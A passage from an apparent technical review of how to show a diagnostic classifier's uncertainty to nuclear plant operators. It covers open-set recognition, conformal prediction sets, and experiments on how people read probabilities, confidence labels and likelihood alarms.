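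A newer method could make the same mistake. Kim, Chae and Koo (2024), in *Application of Open Set Recognition Method for Neural Network-based Models*, presented at the PSAM 17 conference, point out that a real event may be ambiguous or entirely new. They tested OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" output to a trained network. For each known event, OpenMax stores the average raw outputs of correctly classified training cases and the usual distance of those cases from the average. For new data, it gives event n a weight ω_n between 0 and 1, which grows with the distance from that event's average. It then moves that share of the raw output v_n to the unknown class, numbered 0:

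$$v'_n = (1-\omega_n)\,v_n \qquad\qquad v'_0 = \sum_n \omega_n v_n$$

Softmax then runs on the longer list.

The researchers trained three versions of the network without each of three accidents (a loss of coolant, a steam generator tube rupture or a main steam line break). Seven of the nine networks detected more than 99 percent of the withheld cases. The other two, both trained without the steam line break, detected 89.38 and 37.77 percent. Accuracy on the trained accidents fell by at most 1.43 percentage points. These were the best results over a range of settings, and the researchers acknowledge that designers usually have no data on unexpected events to help them choose a setting.

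They did not test ambiguous events, but the formulas suggest what could happen to one. For example, softmax turns raw outputs of 5.41 for A and 5 for B into probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If training cases of A averaged 10 for A and 0 for B, and training cases of B averaged the reverse, this case is far from both averages. With a weight of 0.5 for each event (an invented figure), the outputs for A and B fall to about 2.7 and 2.5, and the unknown output rises to 5.2. The display would then show 87 percent unknown, 7 percent A and 6 percent B, although the readings might be quite typical early in both events.

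A test on the readings themselves, like the one in the Chosun program, is less prone to this error because readings common to two known events are familiar. But it can be slow to flag an unfamiliar accident. Yang and Kim (2019), in *An accident diagnosis algorithm with untrained accident identification*, argued that "unknown" is better than a wrong diagnosis, and tested an autoencoder on a steam line break that was not in its training data. The reconstruction error exceeded the threshold only in the later part of the run, so the program would at first have treated the accident as familiar.

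### Building a prediction set

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores into a prediction set. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the common version, which takes four steps:

1. Set aside n cases with known causes that played no part in training the classifier. These are the held-out cases.
2. Give each one a nonconformity score, which is high when the classifier did badly on it. The simplest is 1 minus the softmax score of the true event.
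3. Choose a tolerated error rate α, sort the n scores from low to high, and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. This quantile is the threshold.
4. For a new case, compute 1 minus the softmax score of every event on the classifier's list, and put in the set each event whose result is no higher than the threshold.

The method then guarantees that

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

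where X is the new data, C(X) the set and Y the true event. The left side is the coverage. The proof assumes that the held-out cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. The new case's nonconformity score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. With 19 held-out cases, it has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18, which gives 90 percent coverage.

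In an invented example, 15 of the 19 held-out cases have nonconformity scores below 0.3, and the last four have 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. A new event arrives with softmax scores of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and therefore nonconformity scores of 0.4 and 0.6. The display depends on the coverage that the designer chose:

| Target coverage | Position in the sorted list | Threshold | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
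| 80% | 16th | 0.35 | Empty |
| 85% | 17th | 0.50 | A |
| 90% | 18th | 0.65 | A or B |
| 95% | 19th | 0.80 | A or B |
| 99% | 20th, which does not exist | None | Every event on the list |

The threshold also depends on how well the classifier handled the held-out cases. If it is right 99 percent of the time with scores near 1, a coverage target of 90 percent produces a threshold close to zero, and a split of 0.6 to 0.4 between A and B gives an empty set. To get "A or B" from such a classifier, the designer would have to set the target at around 99 percent or more.

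*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* lists the possible outputs for two classes as either one alone, both, or neither. "Neither", the empty set, is easy to misread as a message that the event is unknown, but the empty set in the table came from ambiguity between two known events. An event outside the training data can instead produce a softmax score of 0.97 for a wrong event, which gives a set containing only that wrong event. A program that builds sets from softmax scores therefore still needs a separate test for unknown events.

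The display must also make clear that only one of the listed events is thought to be happening. Two names would mean "A and B" in a program that diagnoses several simultaneous events, the kind studied in *Approach to diagnosing multiple abnormal events with single-event training data* by Shin, Cho and colleagues.

### What the coverage guarantee leaves open

*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) interprets a 95 percent prediction set containing diseases B and D as a 95 percent probability that the patient has one of the two. Hullman and colleagues warn against this reading. The 95 percent is an average over many cases and many possible draws of held-out data, and the probability for a particular patient may be higher or lower.

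Average coverage can be high even when the sets fail on one type of event. If 90 of every 100 events are pump faults and the set always includes the true one, but the other ten are leaks that it always misses, coverage is 90 percent. The sets can also fail at one stage of an event. If a tenth of the held-out data comes from the first seconds, when sets contain the true event only 40 percent of the time, and they contain it 96 percent of the time afterward, average coverage is still about 90 percent. Those first seconds are also when close candidates are most likely.

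Designers can set a separate threshold for each type of event or each stage, but this requires more data. A 99 percent guarantee needs at least 99 held-out cases in each group, so setting one threshold for each of the APR-1400's 82 abnormal procedures would take more than 8,000 simulator runs. Cutting each run into one-second windows doesn't reduce the number of runs needed, because windows from the same run are not independent.

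*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the usual guarantee may encourage clinicians to use too few held-out cases, because it holds for any number of them. With 19 held-out cases, as in the example, coverage is 90 percent on average over all the samples of 19 that a designer might have drawn, but about one sample in 20 would produce a threshold with long-run coverage below 77 percent. With 1,000 cases, coverage would typically be within about one percentage point of the target.

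More held-out cases do not help if the plant behaves differently from the simulator. An accident may also produce conditions that the held-out runs never reached, which would violate the assumption of exchangeability. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), which applies the method to a space launcher, cautions that reliability could fall when new data differ significantly from the held-out data. Some versions of conformal prediction adjust the threshold after each observed error, but they would be hard to use during an abnormal event because nobody knows which sets were wrong until the cause is known.

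Two railway studies are closer to industrial diagnosis. *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) describes a classifier for faults in track circuits, which detect trains. It recommends naming the two most likely faults at 99 percent confidence, and describes this as especially useful early on, when the signals of different faults look alike. Hyojin Kim drew the opposite conclusion from the same early ambiguity, but maintenance planners have more time than operators responding to a reactor disturbance. *Scalable, Technology-Agnostic Diagnosis and Predictive Maintenance for Point Machine using Deep Learning* (2025) describes a system that builds prediction sets for the machines that move railway switches, then shows staff one fault type with a confidence level derived from the set. Neither study reports whether maintenance staff made better decisions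 as a result.

### Experiments with people

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomized trial with 450 paid online participants. Each person did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. For each task, one group had no help, one saw the model's top three answers, and one saw a conformal set. The sets and the top-three lists contained the right answer about equally often, and neither included scores or a ranking.

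People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with top-three lists on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the emotion task they scored 59.1 percent against 55.4 percent. The sets were also shorter, averaging between 1.68 and 2.49 answers, and helped most when they contained only one, so the trial is weaker evidence for showing "A or B" than its overall result suggests. No group saw only the model's top answer, but on two of the three tasks that answer was more accurate than the people using sets. Participants had no time limit for answering, and the sets did not consistently make them faster.

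Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, included a condition that showed a single answer. They recruited 600 people online, and each person labeled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Participants saw either no predictions, the top answer with its softmax score, the top ten answers with their scores, or a conformal set sorted by the model's confidence. Twelve of the 16 images had heavy blur, snow or frost added, so they differed from the images used to train the model and set the threshold.

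| Display | All images | Hard distorted images, sets averaging 30 labels | Hard distorted images, sets averaging 91 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 41% | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| Top answer | 63% | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| Top ten | 64% | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Prediction set | 66% | 45.1% | 51.1% |

*Share of labels that participants got right.*

Overall, the three displays performed almost equally, but the results differed greatly between easy and hard images. On easy distorted images, where the model's top answer was always right, people who saw only that answer scored 89.6 percent and people who saw sets scored 79.5 percent. On the hard images in the middle column, the top answer was always wrong, and people who saw it did worse than people with no help, which is misuse in the sense used earlier. The sets included the right label for nine in ten of the hard distorted images, but people found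 it only about half the time. With the largest sets, they did no better than people with no help. A control-room set of two or three procedures would be much easier to search, so the poor results with long lists may not carry over to control rooms.

Some designers would go further and make people choose from the set. In a large study of image labeling, *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) found that people restricted to the set were more accurate than people free to give any answer. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024), people with a free choice did worse because they rarely gave a right answer that was missing from the set, and more often gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right one. But in such studies, the correct label for every image is one the classifier was trained on. A plant can have an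 event that the classifier was never trained on, and a crew restricted to the set could not then choose correctly.

Neither Cresswell and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested plant operators, and two more recent evaluations of prediction sets did not measure the decisions people made using them. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets with several experts' labels for the same cell images. The sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely classes.

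*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulated two decision-makers, an expert verifier who always finds the true answer if it is in the set and a random guesser who picks any member with equal probability. If 100 events each had calibrated probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, the verifier would get all 100 right from "A or B" and the guesser about 50. Someone who always chose the more probable explanation would get about 60. Removing the probabilities therefore hurts operators who have no way to tell A from B, but does little harm if they can make a discriminating check, an observation that should come out differently under A and B. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a study of lung cancer, similarly treats an ambiguous set as a reason for closer monitoring or another test before anyone changes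 the treatment.

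## How people read stated probabilities

A prediction set such as "A or B" does not show how probable each event is. Whether stating the probabilities, such as 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, would help depends on how readers interpret them. Psychologists have studied this mostly with students and paid online participants, who judged raffles, drawings, share prices or weather forecasts. None of the experiments described here involved plant operators, and few set a time limit.

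### One strong rival or several weak ones

*The Alternative-Outcomes Effect* (Windschitl and Wells, 1998) tested whether people's certainty about one outcome depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the others. One of its six studies used a split of 0.6 to 0.4. Participants read that students take turns cleaning a university's 50 classrooms, and that a teacher wants to know who cleaned a particular room. In one version, Randy cleans 30 rooms a week and Sylvia cleans 20. In the other, Randy cleans 30 and four other students clean 7, 5, 5 and 3. The chance that Randy cleaned the room is 60 percent in both versions.

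Seventy-four people rated Randy's chance on a 21-point scale labeled in words. Their average was 11.9 when he had one strong rival and 13.9 when he had four weak ones, a difference of 0.93 standard deviations. Another 74 people answered on a percentage scale, and their averages of 11.7 and 12.3 did not differ significantly. Windschitl and Wells conclude that people know the chance is the same but feel differently about it, because they intuitively compare the leading outcome with its strongest rival rather than with all the rivals together. The study doesn't firmly establish that the two scales differ, because a direct test of whether the effect was larger on the verbal scale fell short of significance (p = 0.08).

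On a diagnostic display, A at 0.6 should therefore feel less certain beside one rival at 0.4 than beside four rivals at 0.1 each, even though A is equally likely to be wrong in both cases. A is 1.5 times as probable as its strongest rival in the first case and six times as probable in the second. The difference in feeling makes some practical sense, because an operator who prepares the procedure for a single strong rival covers all of the remaining probability, whereas preparing for one of four weak rivals covers only a quarter of it.

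The effect also appeared when participants had nothing to calculate. In another of the studies, 152 people saw a weather map that gave their town a 27 percent chance of a hurricane strike. They were more concerned when the map divided the remaining probability among six stretches of coast (7.0 on a nine-point scale) than when it gave a single stretch 70 percent (6.1), but both groups were equally inclined to flee inland (7.3). Choices did shift when 80 students picked one of two raffles that gave them equal chances of winning. Sixty-five percent avoided the raffle in which one rival held several entries. Avoiding it did not reduce their chance of winning, so the result is weak evidence that an operator would abandon the more probable diagnosis for a less probable one. Windschitl and Wells suggest that a physician's confidence in a diagnosis might vary in the same way, but they did not test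 this.

They also asked people which other player in a raffle they would most like to know about. Of the participants who held the most tickets and had a preference, 36 of 45 chose the strongest rival. A program that displays only diagnosis A, as confirmed, omits the rival diagnosis, which is the kind of information most of these participants wanted first.

*The influence of alternative outcomes on gut-level perceptions of certainty* (Windschitl and Young, 2001) reports three experiments with hypothetical raffles that replicated the effect. *The Dud-Alternative Effect in Likelihood Judgment* (Windschitl and Chambers, 2004) reports that adding very weak rivals can make the leading outcome feel more likely. In its last experiment, 193 students estimated their chances in raffles, either on a percentage scale or on a line without numbers, and either at their own pace or within three seconds.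 In one raffle, the student held 23 tickets against 15, a chance of 60.5 percent. Two more players with 3 and 2 tickets reduced it to 53.5 percent. Across all the raffles, students who used the line under time pressure gave estimates about 4 points higher, out of 100, when such players were present. Students who used percentages without a time limit correctly gave lower estimates, by about 4 points.

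A full list of softmax scores usually ends with very unlikely candidates. If a screen shows A at 0.58, B at 0.39, C at 0.02 and D at 0.01, the last two could make a hurried reader slightly more confident in A. Leaving them out is also risky, as the early 3 percent candidate in the Ningde run showed.

People's prior beliefs about an event also affect how they read its probability. In *The Interpretation of "Likely" Depends on the Context, but "70%" Is 70%—Right?*, Windschitl and Weber (1999) told participants that a doctor had given a traveler a 30 percent chance of catching malaria. Participants were more certain that the traveler would catch it on a trip to India than on a trip to Hawaii, although the stated chance was the same. An operator who associates a certain pump with trouble might likewise be more certain that the pump is at fault than that a reliable valve is, even if each is given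 a probability of 0.4.

### Treating the leading candidate as certain

Operators use a diagnosis to predict what the plant will do next. If A and B are the only candidates, the probability of some later observation Z is

$$P(Z) = P(Z \mid A)\,P(A) + P(Z \mid B)\,P(B)$$

Suppose a tank's level has a 0.8 probability of falling within the next minute if explanation A is correct, and 0.1 if B is (invented figures). If A has a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, the probability of a fall is (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.1) = 0.52. An operator who considers only A would put it at 0.8. If the level holds steady for that minute, the probability of A drops to 0.25 by Bayes' rule. An operator who regards A as settled may instead explain the reading away, as the shift supervisor at Three Mile Island did with the hot pipe.

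Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross reported in 1994 that when people are unsure which category something belongs to, they usually predict its features from the most likely category alone. Murphy, Chen and Ross (2012), in *Reasoning with uncertain categories*, studied when people do this. The participants, New York University students and other local people, looked at colored shapes that different children had supposedly drawn. In a typical problem, one child had drawn seven squares, four in one color and three in a second, and another child had drawn four squares, all in the second color. Participants then predicted the color of a new square by an unnamed child. The first child is more likely to have drawn it, and that child's drawings alone suggest the first color. Both children's drawings together favor the second color, by seven squares to four.

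| What participants did or read before predicting | Predictions that fit the use of both categories |
|---|---|
| Named the more likely child and gave that child's probability | 34% |
| Wrote down a probability for every child | 69% |
| Read that the chances were, for example, 67% and 33% | 32% |
| Judged two children equally likely | 48% |

*The rows come from three experiments. In the last two, the comparison group, which named the more likely child, scored 47 percent.*

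The third row is closest to a diagnostic display because people were told the probabilities, and there is no sign that this helped. The groups had only 15 people each, so the apparent drop from 47 to 32 percent could be chance, but a pilot study with 30 people found no benefit either. Some of the answers that fit both categories were probably mistakes. Murphy and colleagues estimate that only about 25 percent of responses truly combined the two categories.

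Even when the probabilities were 50/50, about half the predictions followed one arbitrarily chosen child. When one child's drawings appeared above the other's, 14 of 16 participants chose the upper one. This result suggests that position alone could favor the top diagnosis in a ranked list when the scores are almost equal.

A further experiment used a split of 0.59 to 0.41. When the researchers asked how probable the more likely child was, 55 percent of the predictions that followed used that child alone. When they asked about the less likely child, 57 percent used that child alone, even though participants had been told the question was not a hint. A control-room prompt to "check for B" could likewise lead operators to replace one premature diagnosis with another.

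Ross and Murphy (1996), in *Category-based predictions*, found the same tendency with short stories as with drawings, even when they emphasized the uncertainty. Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2020), in *Belief digitization*, found in eight studies that people treat uncertain information as either true or false when they draw further conclusions from it. In *Belief Digitization in Economic Prediction* (Johnson and Hill, 2017), online participants read that a foreign government had a 70 percent chance of raising public spending and a 30 percent chance of cutting it. They predicted a 0.37 percent rise in the US stock market when only the less likely policy was said to be good for it, and a 0.33 percent rise when neither was. Johnson and Hill calculated that the first figure should have been about 1.75 percent. Participants had in effect ignored the 30 percent chance of a cut, regardless of their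 experience with investing.

The results are less one-sided when people choose an action. Chen, Ross and Murphy (2014), in *Decision making under uncertain categorization*, gave online participants short stories with two possible categories, at about 65 and 35 percent, and a table showing how well each action would work for each category. In one story, a professor cannot remember whether a student is studying science (65 percent) or business (35 percent), and must choose a book to bring. The first book is useful to 65 percent of science students but only 3 percent of business students. The second is useful to 41 percent of science students and 78 percent of business students. Taking both possible majors into account, the first book has a 43 percent chance of being useful and the second has a 54 percent chance.

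Participants chose the compromise, the action that was best across both categories, 56 percent of the time. In a second pair of experiments, which offered three actions and made participants report the probabilities first, they chose it 70 percent of the time. But when the leading category had a probability of 90 to 95 percent and the compromise was no longer the best choice, they still picked it 24 and 34 percent of the time. The layout led some people to consider the second category even when it should not have changed their choice. Chen and colleagues suspect that some people simply averaged the success rates in the table.

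This difference matters when two diagnoses are almost equally probable. If operators must pick one procedure and a mistake either way would have similar consequences, choosing diagnosis A at a probability of 0.6 is correct, and reasoning from A alone does no harm at that step. But it can lead them to miss an action that would be safe under both diagnoses, or to overlook signs that the plant is not behaving as A predicts.

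### What weather forecasts show

Research on weather forecasts gives the strongest support for showing probabilities to people without special training. Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, review this work, much of it from their own group. In several experiments, people who received numerical uncertainty estimates made better economic decisions and trusted the forecast more than people who received a single value. The benefit held regardless of education. In another researcher's study, farmers in Zimbabwe with little formal schooling chose crops and then spun a wheel whose sections represented the chances of a wet or dry year. Their choices improved with practice. Operators rarely get such practice from real abnormal events, though a training simulator could provide it.

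The same group also found the deterministic construal error, in which people mistake an expression of uncertainty for a definite quantity. Savelli and Joslyn showed participants a temperature forecast with a bracket marking the range expected to contain the true value 80 percent of the time. Although a prominent key explained each number, 36 percent of participants read the ends of the bracket as the day's high and the night's low. The researchers tried broken lines, blurred ends and a key inside the graphic, but none of these changes really helped. When they replaced the graphic with text, 94 percent identified the forecast temperatures correctly.

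Experts also misread displays of probability. In one study, a third of professional forecasters thought a stronger color meant more rain, when it meant a higher probability of rain. People misread plain percentages too. When German respondents read that the chance of rain was 30 percent, most thought it would rain in 30 percent of the area or for 30 percent of the time. A reader could similarly take 0.6 for fault A and 0.4 for fault B to mean that both faults are present and that A causes 60 percent of the trouble.

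Stated probabilities probably help more in the forecasting tasks than they would in plant diagnosis. A person deciding whether to issue a freeze warning considers one event and can compare its probability with the cost of acting. An operator with two almost equally probable explanations has to compare two causes, each with its own procedure, and the weather experiments did not test that choice.

### Percentages, words, counts and bars

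Verbal labels are the least precise way to show that two candidates are close. Joslyn and Savelli cite studies in which people put "likely" anywhere between 0.5 and 0.99, while "possible" meant about 0.05 to some people and about 0.55 to others. An operator who sees "A likely, B possible" could therefore infer anything from a tie to near certainty about A. People's average interpretations are more orderly. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a 2022 meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues that arranges 35 expressions in roughly even steps from "impossible" to "definite". But a designer cannot tell from an average how a particular operator will read a word.

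The problem gets worse when a language model generates the words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested how models translate between words and numbers. Most were self-consistent, but a few did no better than chance.

Evidence supports using counts such as "6 of 10 such cases" for some tasks. Joslyn and Savelli report that rows of symbols help people with weak number skills to combine the accuracy of a medical test with the prevalence of a disease. In an experiment with bus arrival times, a plot with more dots over the more likely times was among the formats that led to the best decisions. But participants still showed both biases in the studies of Randy's classrooms and the children's drawings, which also presented counts. Counts also imply a record of similar cases, so for a program trained on simulator runs, the display would have to say that the ten cases were simulated.

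Graphics have no general advantage over numbers in text. In a shipping task, three kinds of chart and a written probability of thick ice led to similar decisions. For people deciding whether to evacuate from a wildfire, a color scale with warm colors for higher risk led to better decisions than text, but only under time pressure. This result is the most relevant to a designer who wants a quick visual cue. However, people disagree about the order of most colors, and control rooms often use color to show an alarm's priority, so an operator could read a diagnosis shown in red as more severe rather than more probable. Bars avoid the color problem, but a longer bar may still look like a larger fault, and none of these studies tested bars for two competing diagnoses.

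*Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that reading a number correctly does not guarantee a good decision. Designers also cannot rely on asking users which format they find clearest. In one study of climate graphics, how well people thought they understood a chart was largely unrelated to how well they actually understood it.

### Probabilities from AI systems

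*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several kinds of support for people who used AI predictions in a reasoning task. People who saw the AI's predicted probabilities recovered from 37.5 percent of its errors, against 16.2 percent for people who read explanations by a language model. But the group with probabilities agreed with fewer of the AI's correct predictions, 75.8 against 84.2 percent. This group had the highest accuracy, 60.5 percent, though the lowest accuracy with any kind of support was 53.5 percent. People without AI scored 24.6 percent. Participants also rated the probabilities the clearest kind of support.

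Calibration may not be enough to make people act on a probability as stated. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, found that the decisions of non-experts followed a classifier's predictions more closely only after a further correction based on prospect theory, a model of how people weigh risks. In this theory, people give moderate and high probabilities too little weight and small ones too much. The curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to choices between gambles in 1992 is

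$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.61$$

The probability weighting curve gives 0.6 a weight of about 0.47 and 0.4 a weight of about 0.37, so the two explanations seem closer together than they are. A display that corrected for this would have to show about 0.79 to make people act as if explanation A had a probability of 0.6. That would be hard to justify in a control room, because an operator might combine the displayed number with other evidence and would then start from a false value. When tested, the correction did not change participants' reported trust in the model.

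Showing uncertainty can also lower people's confidence without making their decisions worse. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), scheduling experts were less confident when a forecast included its uncertainty, but their confidence was unrelated to their performance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high. So an operator who calls a close result confusing may be reporting lower confidence, which is reasonable when the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4.

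### Predictions for close candidates

These experiments suggest predictions about control rooms that none of them tested. The work on single-category reasoning suggests that most operators who see A at 0.6 and B at 0.4 will open the procedure for A and expect the plant to behave accordingly. The danger would then be that operators settle on A too early, rather than the confusion the designers feared. Prospect theory implies the opposite, that operators will treat the two explanations as nearly equal. An experiment could distinguish between these accounts by changing only what B implies for the next reading and recording whether operators' expectations change.

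Operators will probably also feel less sure of A when it has a single strong rival than when the same 0.4 is spread over several weak ones. A short time limit would probably strengthen this intuitive effect, but by only a few points if the raffle results apply here. The lower confidence could prompt a useful check or slow operators down, and the hurricane study suggests that it might not change which action they choose.

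Layout will probably matter more than the choice between "60%" and "6 of 10". Operators will probably give more consideration to B, the less likely diagnosis, if the screen lists what each action would do under each diagnosis, or if they have to enter their own probability for every candidate. Listing the effects of actions could draw attention to B even when A has reached 0.95, and entering probabilities takes time that operators may not have. Operators are probably least likely to misread percentages written in text, with a note that the events are alternatives.

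## Displayed confidence tested on pilots and in laboratory tasks

Most of the experiments on stated probabilities asked people for a judgment or a prediction. Researchers who study how people work with machines have also measured what people do with a program's advice when the screen shows how likely it is to be right. This displayed confidence may be a number, a word, a color or a graph. One of the experiments described here tested thirty flight instructors. The others tested students and other volunteers, and none tested plant operators.

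### Pilots in icing conditions

Ice on an aircraft can make it stall, or lose lift. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a program that used a neural network to detect icing and help pilots respond to it. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the program was overall. The other half saw a graph showing whether its confidence was currently high, variable or low, and how it had changed.

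The pilots with the graph had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing, and they estimated the program's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. This matters when two explanations are almost equally probable, because in the experiments with children's drawings, people seemed to settle on the leading explanation too early.

This study is the best evidence that displayed confidence can help trained professionals, since the pilots flew a realistic simulator and the researchers counted how often a dangerous outcome occurred. But the groups were small, and the program's confidence was unusually informative. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), the program's advice was right on 89 percent of high-confidence trials and only 25 percent of low-confidence trials.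 Many pilots reported rejecting all low-confidence advice, including the quarter that was right.

If a pilot has only two possible responses, that strategy leads to the right one in 75 of 100 low-confidence cases. If an operator applied it to a diagnosis with a calibrated probability of 0.6, it would be wrong in 60 of 100 cases. When a program has only two candidate diagnoses, the leading one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a screen showing A at 0.6 and B at 0.4 presents a different problem from the one the pilots faced. An operator who has learned to distrust any low number could do worse with this screen than without it.

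### Two vehicles at 60 and 40 percent

The experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues comes closer to that split. They asked 131 undergraduates to decide which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. Participants had to weigh travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery, and allow for conditions, such as rain, that could change them. A program recommended one vehicle as Plan A and was right 75 percent of the time. Participants had up to 25 seconds to accept Plan A or choose Plan B, and then learned which was right.

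Sixty-seven of the participants saw each recommendation labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They learned in training that these labels meant 90 and 60 percent confidence. The labels appeared equally often and were accurate. Because there were only two vehicles to choose from, "somewhat confident" meant a probability of 0.6 for Plan A and 0.4 for Plan B.

The researchers also varied how much of the program's reasoning appeared on the screen. For half of the missions, participants saw only how much weight the program gave each criterion. For the other half, they also saw which vehicle it rated better on each criterion and a bar graph of the calculation. The added information made the program's errors visible. If it had overlooked rain on one vehicle's route, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the graph.

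| What participants saw | Right advice accepted (hits) | Wrong advice rejected (correct rejections) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 88% | 73% | 1.99 | −0.31 |
| Labels, all missions | 89% | 72% | 1.98 | −0.33 |
| "Highly confident" | 91% | 64% | 1.80 | −0.53 |
| "Somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% | 1.87 | −0.23 |
| Little of the reasoning | 86% | 72% | 1.81 | −0.25 |
| More of the reasoning | 91% | 73% | 2.15 | −0.39 |

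*The rows for the two labels cover only the participants who saw labels. The last two rows cover everyone.*

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell right advice from wrong advice (discrimination) from how willing they are to accept advice at all (bias). If H is the hit rate, R is the correct rejection rate, and z turns a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve, then

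$$d' = z(H) + z(R) \qquad\qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(R) - z(H)\big]$$

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a negative c means a bias toward accepting. Someone who accepts 84 percent of right advice and rejects 84 percent of wrong advice has a d′ of 2 and no bias. If the two rates change to 93 and 69 percent, d′ is still 2, so the person has only become more willing to accept. To reach 93 percent on both, the person would need a d′ of 3.

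The labels changed how readily participants accepted advice but hardly changed their ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′). When the label changed from "highly" to "somewhat" confident, participants rejected more wrong advice and also more right advice. Over all missions, people with labels chose the right vehicle about 85 percent of the time and people without them about 84 percent.

Showing more of the reasoning helped participants tell right advice from wrong, but almost entirely because they accepted more of the right advice. They rejected wrong advice about as often as before, even though the error was now visible in the graph. They also became more willing to accept advice in general.

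Explanations do not always have this advantage. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people recovered from more of the AI's errors when shown its probabilities than when shown a language model's explanations. The results may differ because students could compare the bar graph with the map item by item, whereas a fluent explanation may make a wrong answer sound right.

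The vehicle experiment gives little evidence that a split of 0.6 to 0.4 confuses people. On "somewhat confident" missions, participants took about 1.7 seconds longer to reach a correct decision than on "highly confident" ones, and rated their workload at 4.5 rather than 4.2 on a ten-point scale. They still chose the right vehicle about 82 percent of the time, although the advice was right only 60 percent of the time. Across all missions, the group with labels was no slower than the group without them. However, the students also had a good deal of evidence of their own, and had been right about 83 percent of the time in 20 practice missions without the program.

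### How much an accurate label can add

Even perfect use of these labels would have helped very little. Suppose advice has a probability p of being right, and a person can judge it independently with discrimination d′. In the standard model, which assumes normal distributions of equal width, the bias that produces the most correct decisions is

$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

For advice that is right 60 percent of the time, this gives an ideal bias of about −0.22, and the students' average was −0.23. For advice that is right 90 percent of the time, the ideal is about −1.22, but their average was −0.53. So they treated the weaker advice almost ideally but were too reluctant to accept the stronger advice. They were right on about 88 percent of "highly confident" missions and would have reached 90 percent by accepting every recommendation. The estimate of bias for these missions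 is rough, because each participant received only ten wrong recommendations with that label.

With a d′ of 2, a person who made the best possible use of the program would be right 87.3 percent of the time without labels and 88.8 percent with them. Two groups of about 65 people are too small to detect this difference reliably. The possible gain stays below three percentage points even if the person's own judgment is better or worse than this. For someone with no other evidence, the gain is zero, because accepting the advice is the best choice at both 60 and 90 percent.

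The pilots' display could help much more. If high and low confidence occurred equally often and there were only two responses, a pilot with no other evidence would be right 57 percent of the time by always accepting the advice. Accepting it only at high confidence would raise this to 82 percent. The two experiments therefore conflict less than they seem to, because low confidence made rejecting the advice the best choice for the pilots but not for the students.

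An accurate 0.6 is still useful to operators who have other evidence, because it tells them how strong that evidence must be to change the diagnosis. If A is at 0.6, an observation must favor B by more than 1.5 to 1, and if A is at 0.9, by more than 9 to 1. Operators who can make a check that distinguishes A from B can use the displayed number to decide how much to trust the result. The calculation also assumes that a person judges every recommendation equally well. Students spent extra time on "somewhat confident" missions but did not discriminate better, although designers might hope that a low number would have that effect by prompting people to look harder.

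### Alarms with more than two levels

People who respond to an alarm may have no evidence except the alarm itself. An ordinary alarm either sounds or stays silent, and designers usually set its threshold low so that it misses few real problems. This produces many false alarms, so people start to ignore the alarm, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed likelihood alarms, which have additional levels to show how likely a real problem is. They tested the idea on only four people.

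Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared an ordinary alarm with a likelihood alarm in a much simplified simulation of a chemical plant. Their 60 participants had to repair faulty containers of product while also calculating and sending orders for chemicals. Both systems produced 68 alerts per 100 containers. The ordinary system's alerts all looked the same, and 43 percent were right. The likelihood alarm divided its alerts into 16 red alarms, 88 percent of them right, and 52 amber warnings, 29 percent of them right.

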